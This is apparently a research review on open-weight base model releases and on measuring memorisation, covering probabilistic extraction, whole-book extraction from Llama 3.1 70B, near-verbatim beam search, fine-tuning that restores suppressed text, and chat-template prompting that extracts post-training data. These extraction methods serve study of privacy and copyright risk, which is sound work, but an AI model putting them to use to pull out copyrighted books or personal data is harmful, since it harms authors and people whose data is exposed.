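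Two other explanations are plausible, though neither appears in MiniMax's reply or OpenAI's help page. A base model has had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, so a company may consider it riskier to publish. Producing the base model is also the expensive part of the work, and a competitor could build its own assistant on it. Neither explanation is fully convincing, because anyone with the post-trained weights can already build a product on them or train away the refusals.

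### Whether base releases are becoming rarer

Moonshot AI published a base model with K2 but not with K3. DeepSeek published two in April 2026 but apparently none with its September model. Trinity, Tiny Aya, DeepSeek-V4 and Ling-2.6, all from 2026, do include base models, so developers are still releasing them, even for models with a trillion weights or more.

The evidence for a decline therefore comes mainly from two companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and DeepSeek's part of it is the first model of a new family. DeepSeek (2026) has announced a larger V4.1-Pro, and its release will be a better test. Moonshot released K2's base model in the same month as the assistant, but hasn't released K3's in over two months. That delay is some evidence of a decline, though Moonshot could still publish the model.

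Eight releases are too few to estimate how often developers release base models, particularly without the newest Gemma, MiMo, Nemotron and Mistral models. The rate would also depend on what is counted. If a developer publishes base versions of its five smallest models but not of its largest, it is very open by number of models, but a researcher who wants to know what the most capable model learned in pretraining has no base model to study. For safety research, the most useful measure would probably be the share of each developer's strongest open-weight models that come with their own base model.

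### Why "base" has become less exact

Base models used to be trained only on large amounts of ordinary text. Many developers now end pretraining with a separate stage, often called mid-training, in which they replace much of the web text with a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture. It has more mathematics and code, and often includes instructions with answers, worked solutions and text written by other language models. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so developers still call it a base model. But a model trained on millions of questions followed by helpful answers will tend to answer a question, where an older base model might have continued with more questions.

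If a base model and its post-trained version both flatter the user, the habit presumably came from people, provided that pretraining used only ordinary human text. But if the last stage of pretraining included transcripts of an AI assistant, the habit may have come from that assistant, and comparing the two models doesn't reveal which source is responsible. Even a developer who adds no such material on purpose will include some of it, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot output.

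OLMo 3 has this problem too, since its mid-training mixture includes instructions and reasoning traces. But the Allen Institute publishes the mixture and checkpoints from different stages, so researchers can look up what the model was trained on and test it before and after mid-training. For Trinity Large, Arcee took the simpler approach of publishing both the finished base model and TrueBase, a checkpoint from earlier in the same run, before it added instruction data. Releasing TrueBase separately suggests that Arcee no longer thought the label "base" was enough to indicate that a model hadn't been trained on instructions.

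Most other developers disclose much less. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a form for the European Union, states that the company used its own and other companies' models to produce synthetic data, but doesn't specify which models or at which stage. The only large public dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A researcher could check whether a passage occurs in Common Crawl but not whether it survived the company's filters. Raschka adds that Inkling's post-training began with text from other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Inkling may therefore differ from its unpublished base model partly because it picked up Kimi's style.

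Repositories offer only unreliable hints about whether a release is a true base model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base* is labeled "conversational" and includes a guide to calling external tools, which is odd for a model that only continues documents. The label probably reflects a chat format among the files, and Moonshot may have copied the guide from the post-trained version. High benchmark scores are also unreliable evidence. DeepSeek's V4-Pro-Base solves 92.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when given eight solved examples. Its pretraining data may have included many worked solutions, or it may just be good at arithmetic.

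The word "base" has other meanings that can mislead someone searching for these models. Thinking Machines Lab recommends Inkling as a "good open-weights base for customization" in an announcement quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about new models. Here "base" means a starting point for customers' own fine-tuning, and Inkling is fully post-trained. Hugging Face's pages also have a "Base model" field, which names the model that a modified file was made from. On AMAImedia's page, that field lists the post-trained V4.1-Flash.

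### What a clean comparison needs

The base weights are enough to answer some questions, such as whether a base model has memorised a passage. But to attribute a difference between two models to post-training, a researcher needs to know what else differs between them, and a good model card would include this information.

The card should first name the exact checkpoint from which post-training started and describe all the training in between. Kimi K2.5, for example, descends from K2-Base, which Moonshot AI published. But according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company first trained K2-Base on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. This nearly doubled its pretraining, since K2-Base had been trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi Team, 2025). If K2.5 can recite a passage that K2-Base can't, the passage may have appeared in the additional data, and the difference may have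 nothing to do with post-training.

The card should also report how much of the late pretraining data consisted of instructions, worked solutions and model-written text, which models wrote that text, and whether the data included refusals. Refusals matter for safety work because a base model that refuses a harmful request may have learned to do so from assistant transcripts. A researcher who doesn't know this could mistake the refusal for a general effect of training on human text.

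Researchers comparing a base model with its post-trained version can easily overlook differences in numerical precision. DeepSeek stores its V4 base models mostly at 8 bits per weight, but in the post-trained versions it stores the expert layers, which hold most of the weights, at 4 bits. If the two versions assign different probabilities to a sentence, the difference therefore reflects both post-training and coarser rounding. Rounding the base model to 4 bits as well doesn't fully solve this if the developer trained only the post-trained version to tolerate rounding. Moonshot did this with K3, simulating 4-bit weights from instruction tuning onwards, so the same problem would arise if it released K3's base model. The best remedy would be a post-trained version at the base model's precision. Thinking Machines Lab provides Inkling at both 16 and 4 bits, so researchers can measure the effect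 of rounding separately, although there is no base model to compare with.

Finally, the card should give the prompts and scoring rules behind its results, because developers usually test base and post-trained models differently. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, DeepSeek reports 55.2% for V4-Pro-Base and 45.0% for the post-trained model with reasoning switched off. This gap may come from the test setup rather than from post-training erasing facts, since DeepSeek gave the base model 25 example questions with answers before each test question and may also have scored the two models differently. With maximum reasoning, the post-trained model gets 57.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, post-training appears to raise the score from 73.5% to 82.9% even without reasoning.

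Prompts also affect the score of a single base model. DeepSeek's April card lists V4-Pro-Base at 83.1% on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, with no examples in the prompt, while the September card lists it at 84.4% with three to five examples. A researcher can avoid much of this uncertainty by running both models on identical text and comparing their probabilities directly. Otherwise, a base model that fails to follow a chat format would appear to lack the knowledge being tested.

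OLMo 3 comes closest to meeting these requirements. DeepSeek's V4 model card covers precision and prompts well but describes the pretraining data only as more than 32 trillion "diverse and high-quality" tokens.

### Licences and research

Most of the licences in the table place few restrictions on researchers. The MIT licence on DeepSeek's models and the Apache 2.0 licence on Inkling allow anyone to modify and share the weights. OpenAI adds a usage policy to Apache 2.0, so researchers who plan to test harmful uses of gpt-oss have to check that policy too. Cohere limits Tiny Aya to non-commercial use, which suits a university but could exclude a safety team at a company.

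Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K2 licence required only very large commercial products to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps that rule and adds one for businesses that give others access to language models. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. The licence exempts internal use from both conditions, so neither applies to a laboratory that fine-tunes K3 on its own machines and shares it with nobody outside. A small academic group that publishes a modified version wouldn't reach the thresholds.

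The indirect effect may be larger. Few academic groups can run K3, whose files take up 1.56 terabytes, so many will depend on commercial hosts that do need an agreement. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day of its release, most at Moonshot's own price, so the condition hadn't kept other hosts away.

Permission to redistribute also protects research after a developer stops offering a model. DeepSeek announced in September that it was phasing out V4-Pro, and that from the 14th its API would answer requests for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash. API users lost V4-Pro less than five months after its release, but the MIT licence lets anyone who had downloaded the weights share both the base and post-trained versions.

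## Measurements of memorisation in open-weight models

Researchers who have a base model and some of its training text can measure how much of that text the model memorised. They have done so for emails, encyclopedia articles and novels, with results ranging from almost nothing to an entire book. The results also depend heavily on the test, because the most common one gives only a yes-or-no answer.

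### The yes-or-no test

This test checks whether a model, given the first part of a training passage (the prefix), reproduces the rest (the suffix) exactly under greedy decoding. It takes one run per passage and gives the same result every time, so developers often use it to report memorisation in new models. But choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely continuation overall.

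*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. The model ranked the true next token first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token there and the text drifted away from the original, so the passage failed the test. From the 38th token on, the model again ranked the true token first when it was given the true text up to that point. A user who samples from the model would get the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

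The test can also overstate how easily a passage can be extracted. A passage passes if every true token is the most likely one at its position, whether that token's probability is 0.99 or 0.40. Most products sample tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one, so a passage that passes may hardly ever appear in their output.

### From a probability to a number of attempts

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes or no with q, the probability that the model gives to the true continuation. The researcher computes q with the chain rule, in a single pass through the model. One sample fails to match with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one exact match in n samples is therefore:

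1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Setting this equal to a chosen chance p and solving for n gives the number of samples needed:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose that the suffix has 50 tokens and that the model gives each of them the same probability.

| Probability of each token | q | Samples for an even chance of a match | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 9 | 38 |
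| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 48,600 | about 210,000 |

All three passages pass the yes-or-no test, since a token with a probability above one half is always the most likely one. But the second is about 5,400 times more likely to appear in a sample than the third. A tester who could only read the model's replies would see the second passage about 77 times in a thousand samples and would almost certainly never see the third. A researcher with the weights can calculate q directly for both passages, using the same amount of computation for each.

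The formula assumes independent samples from the same prefix. Hayes and colleagues checked it by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the predictions.

They deliberately don't say how many attempts should count as a risk, because that depends on the text. Someone looking for a credit card number can check each candidate against an outside source, so one correct reply among hundreds may be enough, while a stock phrase is harmless even if the model produces it every time.

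### Emails in the Pythia models

Hayes and colleagues applied both tests to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in Pythia's training data. With the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia, 1.3% of the passages passed the yes-or-no test, but sampling could eventually produce 9.04% of them. For the 12-billion-weight version, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The higher figure in each pair is a worst case that assumes the attacker has unlimited attempts.

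Someone with only a few attempts would extract fewer passages than the yes-or-no test suggests. With the smaller model, a user needed more than 17 attempts per passage before 1.3% of the passages had an even chance of appearing, and more than 169 for a 99.9% chance.

The choice of test can change which of two models appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaked more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection, when tested with greedy decoding. When the test used probabilities, GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of attempts. A developer who ran only the older greedy test would have wrongly concluded that Pythia was more likely to leak.

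With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by chance. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that the model hadn't seen. Of these, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. So chance explains little of the Enron result. The comparison isn't ideal, though, because spam and office correspondence may not be equally predictable.

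### A procedure for whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which Cooper also led, examines whether models memorised particular books, which an author can't learn from an average over random passages. Its latest version covers 200 books and 14 models.

The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta. This overrepresents famous books, so an average over the 200 wouldn't be a good estimate for the whole collection.

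The researchers tested Llama and Pythia models, whose training data included Books3. They also tested DeepSeek V1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, whose developers haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, and Microsoft's Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. They restricted the study to what they call completion models, which continue a text. A chatbot given half a page of a novel may start discussing it, even if it could have recited the next half page. This is one of the clearest practical reasons for researchers to want base weights.

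For each book, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the first 100 tokens. The first 50 are the prefix and the next 50 are the suffix.
2. Compute q for the suffix, assuming that the software samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step.
3. Move 10 characters forward and repeat, until the end of the book.

*The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 of these windows. They overlap because outsiders usually don't know how a developer divided the book for training, and a small shift in the starting point can change the result. The researchers ran over 3,000 experiments, which took 394 days of GPU time.

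They count a suffix as extracted if q is at least 0.1%. Over 50 tokens, even this threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token. At 0.1%, someone would need to sample about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the suffix.

The main result for each book is its coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix. A suffix of 50 tokens is around 200 characters long, so about 20 windows cover each character, and the character counts if extraction succeeds in any one of them. Coverage therefore measures the best case for extraction at each point in the book. It does not show whether someone could extract the pieces in one continuous run.

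### Results by model and book

Most of the models memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, coverage was below 2% for most books. Its extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was about 0.6%.

Despite this low average, Llama 3.1 70B memorised a few books almost completely. Its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had high extraction probabilities throughout George Orwell's *1984*. The next table compares its coverage of *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* at thresholds stricter than 0.1%. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the authors who sued Meta.

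| Model | Book | q at least 1% | q at least 10% | q at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

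Llama 3.1 70B would produce the exact next 50 tokens in at least half of its attempts for over 40% of *Harry Potter*. Llama 1 65B is almost as large, and Meta trained it on Books3 too, but it would do this for only 4.4% of the book. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions generally memorised more than older ones.

Differences between developers are just as large. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. A book's presence in the training data therefore doesn't determine how much of it a model memorises. The number of copies probably matters, since fans and reviewers often quote popular books online, but the study wasn't designed to separate the causes.

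Larger models usually memorised more than smaller ones. *Sandman Slim* is an exception at the strictest threshold, where the small Pythia model has higher coverage than Llama 3.1 70B. Both figures are low, so the difference may come mostly from copyright notices and other standard text.

Low coverage may also mean that the prefix was too short. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The same model memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but some long stretches stayed below the threshold at every prefix length.

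### How the researchers ruled out chance

A fluent model might guess the next 50 tokens of a predictable book without having seen it. The researchers tested for this in two ways, both using text that the model couldn't have memorised from the book itself.

Researchers tested Phi 4 on *We Were Eight Years in Power* and found extractable text in only four small areas, all famous quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 very probably learned these from other sources. An extracted passage is therefore evidence that the passage was somewhere in the training data, but it doesn't prove that the developer used the book. Similarly, the seven largest models all memorised the same two areas of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote.

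Second, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training data for Llama 3.1 was collected. They extracted nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these books, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely suffix among about 62,000 had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, even with long prefixes, which is more than a trillion times lower than the 0.1% threshold. Chance is thus a very poor explanation for the results on *Harry Potter*, and the threshold could be far lower without letting in many accidental matches.

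### What ordinary users would see

These measurements show that the text is in the weights, but not how often ordinary users would see it. The expected number of times a passage appears is the number of people who enter a prompt that could lead to it, multiplied by the probability that the model then produces it. The researchers measured only that probability, q, and only for prompts taken from the text just before the passage. If a million people entered the prefix of a passage with a q of 0.1%, about a thousand of them would see the exact continuation, but very few people type 50 consecutive tokens from a novel into a chatbot.

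No one would pirate a book this way, because they would need half of the book to supply the prefixes and might have to make a thousand attempts at each suffix, with no way to tell which reply was right. Most people use post-trained models inside commercial products, and researchers need other methods to extract text from those.

In one case, however, the researchers needed hardly any of the book's text as a prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue with beam search, a method that follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The program generated 50 tokens at a time and added them to the next prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest ones, so from then on the prompt contained only the model's own output. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's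 Stone*, which scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics.

Llama tended to produce an end-of-text token after each chapter, so the researchers helped it continue by having their program replace that token with the next chapter heading. This required control over the decoding software, which anyone who runs the weights has but users of a chat product generally don't. The researchers present the result as an extreme case, and most of the other books they tested are far less extractable.

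### Legal conclusions

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* draws three conclusions about American copyright law. A model that memorised a substantial part of a book may legally be a derivative work of it, though fair use could still protect the developer and courts had so far been unreceptive to the argument. It may be practical to generate infringing copies in a few cases. Class actions are a poor fit for such claims, because memorisation varies so much between books, even those by the same author.

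The first conclusion could affect open-weight developers more than others. If the weights contain a copy of a book, every download may distribute another copy, whereas a company that keeps its weights private distributes only the model's replies. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they also oppose blanket protection, since developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. Co-author Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, discloses that he has represented AI companies in copyright litigation.

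### Near-verbatim matches

The tests so far require an exact match, so a passage fails if the model puts a space after a dash where the book has none. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a way to include such near misses using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. In the main experiments, a 50-token continuation counts as a near-verbatim match if this distance is at most 5.

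The change can be large for a single passage. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B gives the exact continuation a probability of 14.3%. The greedy continuation, which differs slightly from the book, has a probability of 14.8%, and another close variant has 6.7%. Together with the other near matches the researchers found, these add up to about 72%, so a user would get something very close to Fitzgerald's text nearly three times out of four. The yes-or-no test still counts the passage as a failure.

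Adding up the probabilities of all near matches exactly is impossible in practice, because a 32,000-token vocabulary gives more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens in a 50-token passage. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably requires around 100,000 samples per passage.

The researchers use a modified beam search instead. The program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, and keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. After the last token, it takes all 800, discards those that differ too much from the true text, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. Every continuation it counts is a near match with an exactly known probability, so the total is a lower bound on the true probability of a near match. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20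 samples.

The search finds most of what matters because a continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can contain at most nine tokens that aren't the model's top choice. Each such token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the probability of the whole continuation to at most 0.5¹⁰, just under 0.1%. In a test on one passage with Llama 2 7B, the lower bound was 89% of the value the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples.

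For 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the share of extractable passages depends on the test as follows.

| | Exact match | Up to 5 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The newest test gives an estimate about four times as high as the oldest, and using probabilities and counting near matches each account for a good part of the increase. Rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 articles published after the training data ended, so the looser definition didn't simply let in more accidental matches.

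The researchers found 4,324 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that could be extracted from Llama 2 70B. Of these, 1,606 counted as extractable only because near matches were included, and for 1,289 of those the exact text had a probability of zero. The software samples each token from only the 40 most likely, so the exact text is ruled out if any of its tokens falls outside them. In one such case, the model reproduced the passage with a probability of 78%, except that it added a space after a dash. Many of the other differences were also in spelling and punctuation, perhaps because the training data contained several editions of the novel.

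Near matches like these are clearly copies when the text is prose, and the exact test was too strict there, but the looser test may be misleading for personal data. Changing one digit produces a different phone number, and five edits are more than enough to change a name or an address. The researchers say near-verbatim text poses similar privacy risks to exact text, but for personal data someone would have to check that the sensitive part was correct.

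The effect also varies by model and text, so researchers can't apply one correction factor to older results. As model size increases, the exact text's share of the near-verbatim probability falls for Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby* but rises sharply for Pythia on the Enron emails.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

The 0.1% threshold was a cautious choice that the controls supported, but the researchers didn't calculate it from the controls. In their later work, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold by measuring how predictable comparable text is when the model hasn't seen it.

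They first applied this to Wikipedia and OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from articles in the training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training cutoff. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. But the unseen passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was prediction without memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Studies that count short matches without such a comparison may therefore substantially overstate memorisation.

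Using probabilities lets the researchers choose the false-positive rate in advance. They compute q for every unseen passage, set a threshold that only about 0.1% of those passages exceed, for example, and count the training passages above it. After subtracting the expected false positives, they get a memorisation rate of 2.64% for 50-token suffixes and 1.06% for 10-token suffixes. The short suffixes are much easier to generate but provide weaker evidence, since the model can predict many of them without having memorised them.

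For books, Cooper and colleagues compared a title in Llama's training data with a newer one by the same author. They used the highest q in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. They first had to remove quotations from the newer book, because these may repeat text that the model has seen. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which they compared with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

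The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost nothing of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. One comparison book per title is weak evidence for a threshold, and any quotation that the researchers missed or wrongly removed would change it. But the results are fairly robust to such errors. With thresholds 100,000 times higher, the first three figures are still 28.4%, 46.4% and 55.6%.

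Much of this memorised text cannot realistically be obtained by sampling. Cooper and colleagues propose to call text extractable only if someone could also generate it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly and 18.7% nearly verbatim. The 68.5% is the relevant figure if the legal question is whether the weights contain a copy of the book, but the lower figures are more relevant to the risk that someone extracts the text.

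How many queries someone can make depends on how the developer releases the model. Hayes and colleagues point out that a provider could reduce extraction by limiting the number of queries. A developer can't limit queries to weights that people have downloaded. Those people can also use beam search, which sometimes produces in a single run a passage that would otherwise take thousands of samples.

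## Experiments that compare base and post-trained models

The book measurements used models that continue text, so they don't show what post-training does to memorised text. To find out, researchers give the same text to a base model and to the post-trained model made from it. The two models share an architecture and a pretraining run, so if nothing else differs, post-training must have caused any difference in the results. The same comparison works equally well for studying refusals, factual recall and the network's internal states. It requires both sets of weights, which many developers don't publish.

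### Why a passage may disappear

If a base model recites a passage and its post-trained version doesn't, post-training may have erased the passage from the weights. It may also have left the passage there but made the model less likely to produce it, for example by rewarding paraphrase. Or the test may have missed the passage because of the chat template, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When half a page of a novel appears inside a template, the model may reply to it as a message instead of continuing the text.

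To check for a format effect, a researcher can give both models the same raw text without a template and compute the probability each assigns to the true continuation. If the two probabilities are similar, the template was the problem. If the post-trained model's probability is much lower, the researcher needs a baseline, which is the probability that model assigns to comparable text outside its training data.

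For example, suppose the base model gives a 50-token passage a probability of 0.2, the post-trained model gives it 10⁻⁸, and no unseen passage gets more than 10⁻²⁰ from the post-trained model. Someone sampling from the post-trained model would need about 300 million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage, so a test based only on sampled replies would miss it. But the passage is still at least a trillion times more likely than any unseen one, which means that post-training suppressed it without erasing it.

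Researchers can also briefly fine-tune the post-trained model on other text and repeat the test. If the model then recites the passage, and the fine-tuning data didn't contain it, the passage must already have been in the weights.

| What post-training did | Probability of the passage as raw text | Recall after fine-tuning on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Erased it | As low as for unseen text | Stays low |
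| Made the model less inclined to produce it | Lower than in the base model, but above unseen text | Returns |
| Only added a chat format | About the same as in the base model | High even without fine-tuning |

A real model may show a mixture of these effects. A failed recovery is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because more fine-tuning or a different kind might have worked.

### Books before and after post-training

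*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that a post-trained model can still reproduce text from its training data. The main example was ChatGPT, whose base model is private, so the researchers couldn't measure how much of this reproduction post-training had suppressed.

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B. They gave each model 500-token passages from nine public-domain books on Project Gutenberg and compared the next 30 tokens it produced with the original text. Their main score was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. The base model's median score was above 0.4 for five of the books, and it reproduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* perfectly.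 The post-trained model scored close to noise on all nine.

They then fine-tuned the post-trained model on 500 or 1,000 samples from 43 other Gutenberg books. Its scores rose for the same five books, to around 90% for *Alice*, but stayed low for the four books outside that group. Two of those four were added to Project Gutenberg after Llama's training cutoff, and the other two are so obscure that they may not be in its training data. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the base model's scores, which suggests that fine-tuning restored the post-trained model's access to text it had already learned and taught it little that was new.

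This rules out erasure for the five books. It doesn't separate the effect of inclination from that of format, because Ma and colleagues gave the base model raw text but used a chat template for the post-trained model. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes how the model deals with users. That is plausible, but running the unmodified assistant on raw text as well would have helped.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, made a similar comparison with copyrighted books and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. They divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and fine-tuned models to expand a plot summary into the full excerpt. They then tested the fine-tuned models by giving them only summaries of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. They generated 100 replies per excerpt and measured the share of a book's words that appeared in at least one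 matching run of five or more words. They excluded phrases that were already in the summary.

| Llama 3.1 405B | Share of the book covered |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| Post-trained model | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Post-trained model after fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The base model's longest match was 2,680 words long. Murakami's novels don't contain other authors' books, so the recovered text must have remained in the model after post-training. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

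Five matching words are weak evidence on their own, since common phrases can be that long. In the same study, an ordinary GPT-4o never matched more than 26 words in a row but still had an average coverage of 7.4%. The post-trained Llama's scores are therefore not far above what a model gets by writing a plausible version of the scene, while the fine-tuned model's scores are much too high to be explained that way.

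Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model only needed to learn the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same kind of exercise with different texts, and measured how much of *The Handmaid's Tale* the models reproduced. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels led them to reproduce about as much as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories in the same format led them to reproduce very little, so learning the format can't be the whole explanation. The researchers attribute the difference to the overlap between Woolf's novels and the pretraining data. That may be right, but Woolf's prose is also closer in style to *The Handmaid's Tale* than the simple synthetic stories are, which might account for some of the difference.

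Fine-tuning didn't fully return Llama to 92%. Post-training may have damaged the model's memory of some of the text, or the fine-tuning may have been too limited to recover it. Comparing the probabilities Llama assigns to these passages with those it assigns to unseen text would help show which explanation is right.

### Facts under an identical prompt

The format problem disappears if both models complete the same sentence. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, did this with 100 questions about the areas of lakes, countries and other places. They used prompts such as "The area of X is", which suit a base model, and gave them to the post-trained model both as plain text and through the chat interface. For each question, they sampled 8 to 12 answers from each model, using several wordings, and counted the most frequent answer as correct if it was within 5% of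 the true figure.

| Model | Base, completion | Post-trained, chat | Post-trained, completion | Right answer in at least one sample: base, then post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95%, 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84%, 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82%, 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90%, 87% |

The post-trained Gemma 3 models did no better with the completion prompt than in chat, so prompt format doesn't explain their losses. The differences for Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo are small, and with 100 questions they could be partly chance. Whatever causes the losses seems to depend on how a developer carried out post-training, since Gemma 2 27B lost far less than Gemma 3 27B.

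A fact can be missing from all 12 samples and still be in the weights, since a correct answer with a probability of 1% would fail to appear almost nine times in ten. The last column therefore doesn't show that the post-trained Gemma 3 27B forgot facts, although Khalil and Mourad take it as a sign that it did. They describe the result better elsewhere, where they write that such facts became extremely rare in the model's output. Anyone with the weights could compute the probability of the right answer, or fine-tune the model on unrelated text and ask again.

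Paired experiments also need a comparison with text that was not in the training data, because post-trained models can repeat whatever they are given. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B Instruct on 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, and it repeated both kinds equally often.

### Memorised post-training data

Work on memorisation usually concerns pretraining text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for post-training examples, which companies often regard as a trade secret. Their method relies on the chat template, whose markers normally first appear in post-training. They gave the model only the opening of the template, up to the marker that begins the user's turn, and the model continued with a user's question and an answer.

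They applied this to OLMo 2 13B because the Allen Institute publishes the model's post-training data. They generated a million samples and searched 939,000 instruction-tuning examples for the closest match to each. Measuring similarity by counting changed characters would have missed most matches. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed all four wrong multiple-choice options. The character-based similarity was 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for approximate memorisation.

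Barbero and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They measured the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their lists, which is at most 1. They counted anything above 0.95 as memorised, and the arithmetic question scored 0.986. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what can be extracted.

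The 0.95 threshold is a judgement based on reading examples. The average best match scored 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 without it, so high scores are common on this scale. A firm claim about a particular example would require knowing how often similar questions from outside the training data score above 0.95.

It is surprising that the model writes the questions at all. Conventional instruction tuning computes the loss only on the response tokens, so it doesn't directly make the user's question more likely (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*). OLMo 2 may have learned some of the questions earlier. Barbero and colleagues found that it was much more likely to reproduce examples if similar ones were also in the pretraining or mid-training data.

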